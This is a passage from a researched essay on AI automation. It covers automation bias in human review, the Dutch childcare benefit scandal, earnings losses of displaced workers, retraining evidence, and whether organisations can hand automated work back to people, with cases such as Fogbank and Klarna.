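From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they were wrong, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that one of the risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials who received a high-scoring case got no explanation of the score, so they did not know why the applicant was under suspicion.

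The model only selected people for examination, and officials applied the rule that ruined them. The authority read the law as requiring a parent who had made even a small mistake to repay everything. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate fraudsters on thin evidence and refused them the usual repayment plans. This affected tens of thousands of families, some of whom lost their homes.

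Here too, people could have stopped it. An official could examine a file and find it in order, but a score had marked it as suspicious and her superiors wanted fraud found. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. Parents who sued generally lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each.

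In both scandals, officials chose the rules and other officials and judges defended them, so neither is a case of advanced AI taking power from people. Both are evidence against assuming that people with the right to overrule a system will use it, since those who held that right had budgets to meet, superiors to please or precedents to follow. But the victims eventually won, partly because the errors were simple. A tribunal member could see what was wrong with dividing by 26. She would find it much harder to refute a debt calculated by a model with millions of parameters, especially if the model were usually right.

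### Does human review mean control?

Reviewers can fail even when nobody pressures them, through a form of automation bias that psychologists have studied for decades. In an early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit and gave some students a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. On events the computer failed to flag, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. The gauges worked perfectly throughout, so everyone had the information they needed.

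Professionals also defer to AI when it is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 supposed AI ratings in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the supposed AI rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

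Language models have a similar effect on doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given some flawed advice scored about 73%.

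These experiments show that a person's presence is weak protection against an AI system's errors. They don't show that people with AI do worse overall, because the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. A doctor who follows a system that is right 99% of the time may serve her patients very well.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. This weakens the case for human review as a long-term safeguard. As AI improves, it will be more accurate than the reviewer on more and more decisions. The reviewer's corrections will on average make those decisions worse, which gives the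 organisation a good reason to stop allowing them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that, on the evidence, people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that the promise that someone will catch errors makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not be using at all, and to blame front-line officials when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review.

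His first criticism seems right about oversight as most agencies practise it, but it would be too strong as a claim about all human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline see a computed risk score when they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the staff, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline and estimated that following the scores alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, compared with 9 points when the staff decided.

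Unlike the radiologists, the hotline staff had information that the software didn't. They had spoken to the caller and could read case notes that weren't used to calculate the score, so they could notice when it didn't fit what they knew. A radiologist looks at the same image as the software, and a programmer with twice as many pull requests to approve may read only the automated reviewer's summary. The hotline staff had also learned to judge risk on such calls before the county introduced the score. Their successors won't have that experience, so the hotline may be a better guide to the first years of automation than to later ones.

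Accountability also helps. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite this result and propose using the effect in AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to delay any release that depended on that research. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company that has adopted these audits.

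A cheaper test is to plant errors. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and record how many their screeners notice. An insurer could similarly slip a few invalid claims into each handler's queue. If a handler approves those too, the software is making the decisions. Counting how often she overrules the software is less informative, because a low number could mean that the software is good or that she has stopped checking.

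## Why is it hard for displaced workers to return?

The insurer's ten displaced clerks now have to find comparable work. AI has displaced too few people to show how easily they return to work, so the evidence comes from studies of factory closures, recessions, and one case of sudden automation in the 1920s and 1930s. Most of the workers in these studies found jobs again, but many earned less for years.

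### How economists measure the loss

Suppose a clerk earned €30,000 a year before she lost her job and earns €27,000 five years later. She seems to have lost €3,000. But if similar clerks who kept their jobs now earn €33,000, she is €6,000 worse off than she would otherwise have been. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, define the loss in this second way, as the difference between two expected values:

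E(y | displaced, I) − E(y | never displaced, I)

Here y is a worker's earnings at a given date, and I is the information available about the worker several years before the layoff. The information has to be that early because earnings often begin to fall while the worker still has the job. In Pennsylvania they began to fall about three years before the layoff, and a comparison based only on the last year before it would have understated the loss by nearly 50%.

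Jacobson and colleagues used official records of quarterly earnings in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. They followed 9,568 workers who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there, and compared them with 14,028 who stayed. To exclude people who resigned or performed badly, they looked separately at workers who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30% from their peak in the late 1970s. Six years after leaving, these workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, or 25% of their old earnings. The gap had hardly narrowed since the third year.

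This average covers only people who returned to work, because the sample is limited to those with some earnings in every calendar year. About 20% of long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again. Some had retired or moved away, but others presumably never found a job. The comparison is also demanding, because the people who stayed had kept their jobs right up to 1986. In reality, someone who survives one layoff may lose her job in the next.

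Losses in Pennsylvania may have been unusually large. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first, but no more than 15% after six years. It attributes the difference to the high proportion of displaced Pennsylvanians who had claimed unemployment benefits, since claimants bore most of the losses in both states.

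### Skills that only the old job rewards

A claims clerk knows her employer's forms, its computer system and whom to ask about an odd case. Another employer won't pay for most of that knowledge. The Pennsylvania records show that displaced workers' pay depends heavily on where they go next.

| New job | Long-term loss, former manufacturing workers | Long-term loss, other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow industry | 20% | 18% |
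| Different industry, same broad sector | 18% | 22% |
| Other broad sector | 38% | 34% |

The 34% figure is imprecise because few people moved into manufacturing. Even workers who found a job in the same narrow industry lost about a fifth of their earnings, which means much of what they lost must have been tied to the old job itself. Jacobson and colleagues could not tell whether this was knowledge of the firm, a place on its career ladder or something else.

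After an ordinary layoff, the clerk can apply to another insurer. If AI can read claim forms, other insurers will soon stop hiring clerks too, and she may have to leave the occupation. Her loss could then be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

Technology can also keep displaced workers from returning to an occupation that still exists. Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers ask for had changed in each occupation, and attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. In their account, new jobs in the old occupation require skills that displaced workers lack, so they move to lower-paid occupations that still use the skills they have.

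### Long unemployment as a bad sign

Employers may suspect that others had good reason to reject an applicant who has been out of work for eight months. Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) tested this by sending about 12,000 fictitious applications to about 3,000 American job advertisements and randomly assigning how long each applicant had been unemployed. The share of applicants who heard back fell from roughly 7% after one month of unemployment to roughly 4% after eight, then levelled off. Because the length of unemployment was random, differences in ability could not explain the fall.

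Employers' suspicion of people who have been out of work for a long time can be reasonable, even though it is unfair to many applicants. Suppose half of all newly unemployed clerks are strong candidates with a 30% chance of finding work each month, and the other half are weak candidates with a 10% chance. After eight months, only about 12% of those still looking are strong. An employer who can't quickly tell them apart has reason to interview someone else.

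When jobs are scarce for everyone, employers can infer less about a person from a long spell of unemployment. If the monthly chances of finding work were instead 6% for strong applicants and 2% for weak ones, about 42% of those still looking after eight months would be strong. Consistent with this, Kroft and colleagues found that long unemployment hurt applicants more where the local labour market was tight. So if AI displaced a whole occupation at once, employers would have less reason to hold a long spell against anyone in it, but there would also be fewer jobs to apply for.

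### Age, place and savings

Older workers have less time to recover what they spend on a new start. A course that costs €20,000 and raises someone's pay by €3,000 a year takes almost seven years to pay for itself, which makes sense at 35 but not at 60. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a finding that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to be back in work than those aged 35 to 44. Jacobson and colleagues report in the 1993 version of their Pennsylvania study that losses depended only slightly on age. But 90% of the displaced workers in their sample were between 26 and 48, so the study provides little evidence about people near retirement.

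Where workers lived made a larger difference in Pennsylvania. In 1982 and 1983, unemployment averaged 13.5% in Pittsburgh and 8.5% in Philadelphia, and displaced workers around Pittsburgh later lost $700 a quarter more than those around Philadelphia. Even so, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the average loss would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had been as prosperous as Philadelphia.

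AI may not devastate particular towns the way factory closures did, because office work is spread across the country. Manning and Aguirre calculated the share of workers in each of 927 American urban areas who are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt. In 90% of the areas, that share was between 3.1% and 5.2%. The highest shares were in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

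Savings let a displaced worker wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first one, but the studies that Manning and Aguirre review mostly find that this has little or no effect on pay. In one, severance pay worth two months' earnings led people to search for longer but didn't noticeably raise their eventual wages. Savings do make unemployment much less miserable, and there is some evidence that a lump sum helps people get a permanent job.

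### When many people lose their jobs at once

If 200 people apply for 100 receptionist jobs, each has a one in two chance on average. If 100 displaced clerks also apply, the average chance falls to one in three, even for people whose own work AI hasn't affected.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) compared how much men's earnings fell after mass layoffs when unemployment was low and when it was high. It used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 and added up losses over the 20 years after a layoff, discounting future earnings at 5% a year. The men were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years (NBER, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, 2012). Those laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. Spread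 evenly over the 20 years at the same discount rate, these losses are about 11% and 22% of previous earnings each year.

Displaced workers may struggle to return partly because employers become choosier. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* explains the pattern with a model in which employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards during a recession, and cites studies of job advertisements that found they did so. Displaced workers then have to take less skilled work, and may never return to skilled work.

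Spending falls in a recession, so nearly all employers cut back together. Automation instead makes some goods cheaper, and customers can spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. The 2.8-year figure is therefore probably too high for workers displaced by AI during a boom. It may be about right, or even too low, if AI displaces people faster than the new spending creates work they can do.

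### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the company that ran most of the network, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. In smaller cities the change usually happened all at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dialling by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a city switched.

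Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators from one census to the next. To follow women who changed their names when they married, they used family trees that members of the public had compiled. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that had switched and cities that hadn't.

Ten years later, women who had been telephone operators before the switch were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. That is about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Most would have left anyway, since many women at the time gave up paid work when they married. Very few moved to another job at the telephone company or ran a switchboard for another firm. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Among operators who still worked, the change pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation,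 and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower than it would have been.

The next generation did much better. About 2% of young women's jobs had been operating switchboards, and because turnover was high, it might have been the first job of 10% to 15% of them. Yet young women who came of age after automation were as likely to have work as those who came before. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages had fallen much, though the wage data for the period are poor. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, so firms seem to have found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

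Feigenbaum and Gross note in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that when telephone switchboards were automated, people feared the lost opportunities for young women would never come back. Opportunities for young women did recover, but the women who already had careers as switchboard operators suffered.

So far AI seems to be affecting younger workers more than older ones, the reverse of what happened to telephone operators. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap among young workers but not among experienced ones. One possible reason is that firms have been adopting AI gradually. A firm that needs fewer people each year can hire fewer, but a telephone exchange that automated overnight had to dismiss its operators.

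The case is encouraging evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of jobs to automation. But a mechanical telephone switch, like a power loom, could do only one job, so women who might have become operators could become typists instead.

### Does retraining work?

The best evidence on retraining people whose work AI can do comes from the main American programme for the unemployed, which pays for courses such as nursing or data analysis. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people in about 108,000 spells of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who only got help with their job search. In the nine months after the programme, trainees from occupations with above-median exposure to AI earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more per quarter than their matches.

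People who trained for another occupation highly exposed to AI gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In a revised version of the study that runs to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed work. This suggests that exposed workers benefit more from moving into less exposed occupations than into other highly exposed ones.

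These gains are relative to other jobseekers, so a trainee could gain $1,470 a quarter and still earn less than in her old job. Caseworkers decided who got training and may have picked people who would have done well anyway, although trainees had previously earned about as much as the jobseekers they were matched with. The early gains were also largest when employers badly needed staff. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, warned in a Harvard Gazette interview (2025) against generalising from a programme that mostly serves lower-income displaced workers.

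Jacobs and Canedy (2026) are more pessimistic about the same programme in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*. They analysed over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that pay rises were often just recoveries from a temporary low. Apprenticeships and other employer-led schemes had the best results.

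The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hyman and colleagues counted about 1.6 million spells of occupational training over twelve years, so most of the 23 million records probably belong to people who received only advice or help with their job search. Jacobs and Canedy measure exposure by how routine a job is, which suits older kinds of automation better than language models. Still, a programme that trains so few of its participants would need to grow enormously to cope with mass displacement.

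Firms could retrain people before they lose their jobs. *AI and the Labor Market* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) reports on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey from August 2024. Most firms that expected to use AI within six months planned to retrain staff, and far fewer planned to change how many people they employed. Plans for the next six months are weak evidence of what firms will do once AI can do most of a job.

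### Which workers could adapt?

Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, covering about 96% of American workers, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The score gives equal weight to savings, the share of workers under 55, the density of the local job market, and how similar the occupation's skills are to those other jobs require. It is expressed as a percentile, so a score of 30 means the average person in the occupation is better placed than 30% of workers. AI exposure is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time.

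| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

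Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with an above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, 4.2% of all workers in the sample, work in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Most of these 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work.

The 6.1 million figure depends on the cutoff chosen. Insurance clerks and translators fall just outside the group, although few people would call them well placed to find new work. The scores are also relative, so a quarter of the workforce will always be in the bottom quarter, however easy or hard it is to find a new job, and people who score better than most may still struggle after losing theirs. Manning and Aguirre stress that the scores don't predict who will lose their jobs.

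Exposed workers tend to have more savings, which is the best-supported reason to expect them to cope. Their education is a less certain advantage. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced graduates lost 20% of their wages and high school dropouts lost 3%, perhaps because the graduates' old employers had invested more in training them. Another study found that education reduced the losses.

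### What if AI learns the next job too?

Past displaced workers mostly moved to jobs that the machine couldn't do. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that skills that transfer well today might not help if AI made them redundant across many occupations. A displaced worker can most easily enter jobs that use the skills she already has, but these are often the jobs that AI is likely to be able to do next. A clerk could more easily retrain as a bookkeeper than as a plumber, but software that can replace a clerk is also closer to replacing a bookkeeper.

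A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the clerk needs T years to retrain and can then work for N more years, and that each year there is a chance h that AI takes over the new occupation. The number of years she can expect to spend in it is

(1 − h)^T × [1 − (1 − h)^N] / h

Let the training take two years and cost her €20,000, including lost pay. The new job pays €5,000 a year more than she could earn without training, and she has 20 years left to work afterwards. Ignoring interest, her prospects are:

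| Yearly chance that AI takes over the new job | Chance it still exists after training | Expected years in it | Expected extra earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 11.6 | €58,000 |
| 17% | 69% | 4.0 | €20,000 |
| 30% | 49% | 1.6 | €8,000 |

At 5% a year, retraining is an excellent investment. At 17% she only breaks even, and at 30% she would be better off not retraining. She could train for work that AI is unlikely to learn soon, as the most successful trainees in the revised study by Hyman and colleagues seem to have done. But if millions of people do the same, they crowd those occupations. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care, which has low exposure to AI but could become a worse job if enough of them did so.

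The chance h depends on when employers adopt AI, which can be long after AI becomes able to do the work. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. An operator in Lawrence who moved to the Lowell exchange could have kept her occupation for another 14 years. Software spreads faster than switching equipment, which AT&T had to install building by building. But a job that AI can do may still last long enough to be worth training for.

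AI could also shorten training. If an AI tutor halved the length and cost of the clerk's course, her expected extra earnings at a 30% yearly risk would be about €11,700 against a cost of €10,000, so retraining would be barely worthwhile. This would help most in occupations such as plumbing or nursing, where knowing what to do is only part of the work. It would help less in bookkeeping, because a program that can teach the job well can probably already do much of it.

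Tight labour markets help displaced workers, but they are also the protection most easily lost. Employers who are short of staff will risk hiring a 50-year-old former clerk with a new certificate. If AI displaces people slowly, the shortage can last and most of them will probably find work, though for somewhat lower pay. Rapid displacement would end the shortage and make the results from 2022–2024 a poor guide to what retraining can achieve.

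## Can an automated activity be handed back to people?

Even if the insurer's ten displaced clerks all found other work, the insurer might never again be able to judge claims without AI. Re-entry in this wider sense is about whether people as a group could run an activity again after AI has run it for years. If they could, a firm or a country that ceded too much could reverse that decision.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that people often couldn't take back an automated activity. In their paper on AI and national security, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe AI systems that start with emails and office administration and go on to supervise whole departments and supply chains. Eventually, in their account, nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take command again. They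 compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and expect the harm from switching AI off to keep growing.

The comparison with electricity works well for a sudden stop but badly for a gradual return, because utilities replace power stations and lines one at a time while the rest of the grid keeps running. People also haven't lost control of the grid by depending on electricity, because engineers still know how to run and repair it. Dependence on AI would be much more dangerous if nobody had the equivalent knowledge.

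### What stands in the way

Suppose the insurer used to employ 30 handlers who each judged 20 claims a day, or 600 in total. Since AI took over this work, the firm has doubled its business to 1,200 claims a day.

The firm may have nobody left who knows how to judge a claim. It can fix this with time and money as long as somebody can still teach. If three former handlers come back and each trains two people a year, and their trainees do the same, the firm has nine handlers after one year, 27 after two and 81 after three. Starting with one handler adds only a year, but starting with none is far worse because the firm has to work out the job from scratch.

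The work may also have grown in volume or sped up to suit the machines. The old department of 30 handlers could judge only half of today's claims, but the firm could hire 60. Hiring more people doesn't help when each decision has to be faster than a person can manage. No trader can react within 10 millionths of a second, so people could return to high-frequency trading only if exchanges slowed it down enormously.

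Other systems may rely on the insurer's software for instant answers. A garage's computer might order parts as soon as that software approves a repair. The insurer can't close for three years to train handlers, but it can keep the AI running and move claims to people a few at a time, paying for both during the changeover. This works only if the AI is still good enough to use, so it doesn't help after a breakdown.

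Time and a one-off payment can't stop rivals from undercutting the firm, because the extra cost recurs every year. At €48,000 each, 60 handlers cost €2.88 million a year. Over 250 working days that is €9.60 a claim, which many insurers could probably bear. An army may not be able to accept a similar disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that removed AI from its forces would endanger its security, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched. More training wouldn't solve that problem as long as its adversaries kept their AI.

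### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Relearning a job is harder if the people who did it never wrote down how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) looked for it among American nuclear weapons designers.

Weapons designers have well-established physics to work from and computer programs of up to a million lines. Even so, they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with the right background in physics needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found that he couldn't. In the late 1980s, by one designer's estimate, the country had about fifty good designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design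 work stopped and these people had no successors, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons later would have to reinvent them to some extent, not just copy them. (They were hoping for disarmament, so they thought this loss would be a good thing.)

The best evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from countries that tried to copy the bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Iraq started trying in the mid-1970s, bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the published literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

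These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, so it is impossible to tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests by countries that followed the United States also seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their claim. Some of the designers they interviewed were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own experience.

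MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give reasons why reinventing nuclear weapons would be easier than inventing them. Later designers would know that the task was possible, could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry, and might settle for a crude weapon. An insurer that had forgotten how to judge claims would have similar advantages. It would know that people once did the work, could hire lawyers and accountants, and could accept slower and rougher decisions at first.

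### Losing and recovering Fogbank

The United States lost some of this knowledge and had to recover it. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on American submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and the factory was gone except for a small pilot plant.

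NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new factory, allow two years for relearning the process there, and use the pilot plant for practice in the meantime. But funding for the pilot plant ran out in 2003 and did not resume until 2004, and the factory opened about a year late. It was the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, so its builders were out of practice too. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches, and an urgent effort by its laboratories and factories failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late.

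The missing knowledge turned out to concern an impurity in one of the original ingredients. Fogbank didn't come out right without it, and modern cleaning removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so better records might not have been enough. Keeping the old process going would have preserved the impurity even though nobody knew it was needed.

NNSA says it has produced Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million, excluding the planned cost of the new factory. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute material, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. The overrun was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost.

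So the loss was reversible, and reversing it was fairly cheap for a rich government. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. The group was responding to people who had cited the loss as a reason to design new warheads. GAO's findings partly support the group's argument, because the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own plan.

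But the old warheads stayed in service while NNSA relearned the process, and the Navy could replace their ageing parts. NNSA also had no competitor that could take its customer. An insurer can't draw on claims it has already settled while it relearns how to settle new ones, and a hospital or power grid operator could hardly wait eight years.

### Klarna goes back to people, partly

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that automated work and then went back to using people. In 2024 it introduced an AI assistant for customer service, built on OpenAI's technology, and claimed that the assistant could do the work of 700 full-time agents (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's chats. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year.

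In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost, which lowered quality, Fortune (2025) reported. He now wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. The tech writer Gergely Orosz had tested Klarna's AI assistant the year before and found that it recited the documentation accurately, then quickly passed him on to a person.

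Klarna began the return with two freelance agents, who could work from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours. Siemiatkowski called this an "Uber type of setup". Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and some of its own customers. It kept its policy of not replacing other employees who left, and a spokesperson said the company was still "very much" putting AI first.

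This reversal was much smaller than it sounds. Klarna still had a few thousand human agents at outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, and planned to eventually replace them with the new freelancers. Siemiatkowski later said the change wouldn't necessarily bring mass rehiring, ITPro reported. The AI's workload has also kept growing. By early 2026, the latest date with figures, Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra describes people as a scarce resource that Klarna reserves for difficult cases and premium customers.

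Klarna could easily bring people back because it had always kept some, and because answering customers' questions is a common job that many people have done before. Australia's government could stop Robodebt's automatic accusations after four years, when some of the staff who had investigated cases by hand presumably still worked there. Neither case is much evidence about whether people could take back an activity after twenty years of automation, or in an occupation with only fifty experts.

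Other firms may have reason to hand automated work back to people. Fortune cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return. But the firms with disappointing projects didn't necessarily give the work back to people, since a firm can also respond by buying a better AI system.

### Testing whether people could take over

An organisation can test reversibility by working out how long an activity could run without AI, how many people could do it now, and when they last tried. For the insurer, the first two are connected. Suppose n claims arrive each day, people can judge k of them, and customers will wait at most W days. If the AI stops and handlers take claims in order, the number of days before new claims have to wait too long is

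T = W × k / (n − k)

With 1,200 claims a day and a limit of 20 working days, the result depends heavily on how many handlers remain.

| Handlers available | Claims they can judge per day | Working days before the wait exceeds 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 4 |
| 30 | 600 | 20 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 | 1,200 | No limit |

Even the entire old department would last only 20 days, because the business has doubled. If ten handlers remain and each can train two people a year, the firm needs almost two years to reach 60. The firm therefore couldn't survive a sudden loss of its AI, but could manage a planned return while the AI kept working. A firm that reports only one of these results could look much safer or much less safe than it is.

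The date of the last attempt matters because people overestimate what they can still do. In 2000 NNSA dropped plans for a Fogbank substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA warned that such assumptions are often wrong. An insurer that says it has ten capable handlers should switch the software off for a day, have them judge that day's claims, and have someone else check a sample of their decisions. A day is too short to test whether the handlers could cope with a growing backlog, so the insurer should occasionally try a week.

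Keeping people ready to take over an activity costs money. The warhead assembly plant spent $24 million on standby in one year, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), which designs nuclear weapons, describes new ways of teaching its knowledge and a research centre that preserves it. Governments pay for this because they want to be able to make the weapons decades from now. An insurer's shareholders have less reason to pay for handlers it may never need, and a rival that doesn't employ them can charge less. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every insurer to run the same drills and publish the results.

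## Do people stop learning and lose their skills?

A drill can show whether the insurer's handlers can still judge a claim, but not the reason if they can't. They may have lost the skill by not using it, which is deskilling in the strict sense. They may never have acquired it, because AI did the work they would have practised on. Or they may have decided not to train because they expected AI to make the skill worthless. Learners do seem to acquire less skill when AI does their practice for them. The evidence on deskilling is mixed, and the argument that people will choose not to train is still mostly theory.

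### Doctors and pilots out of practice

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

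The fall is statistically significant and remains after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result.

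Another figure from the study supports his doubt. In the later period, doctors working with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than without it a few months earlier. Either AI made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they lost focus more than skill, and might soon recover their focus.

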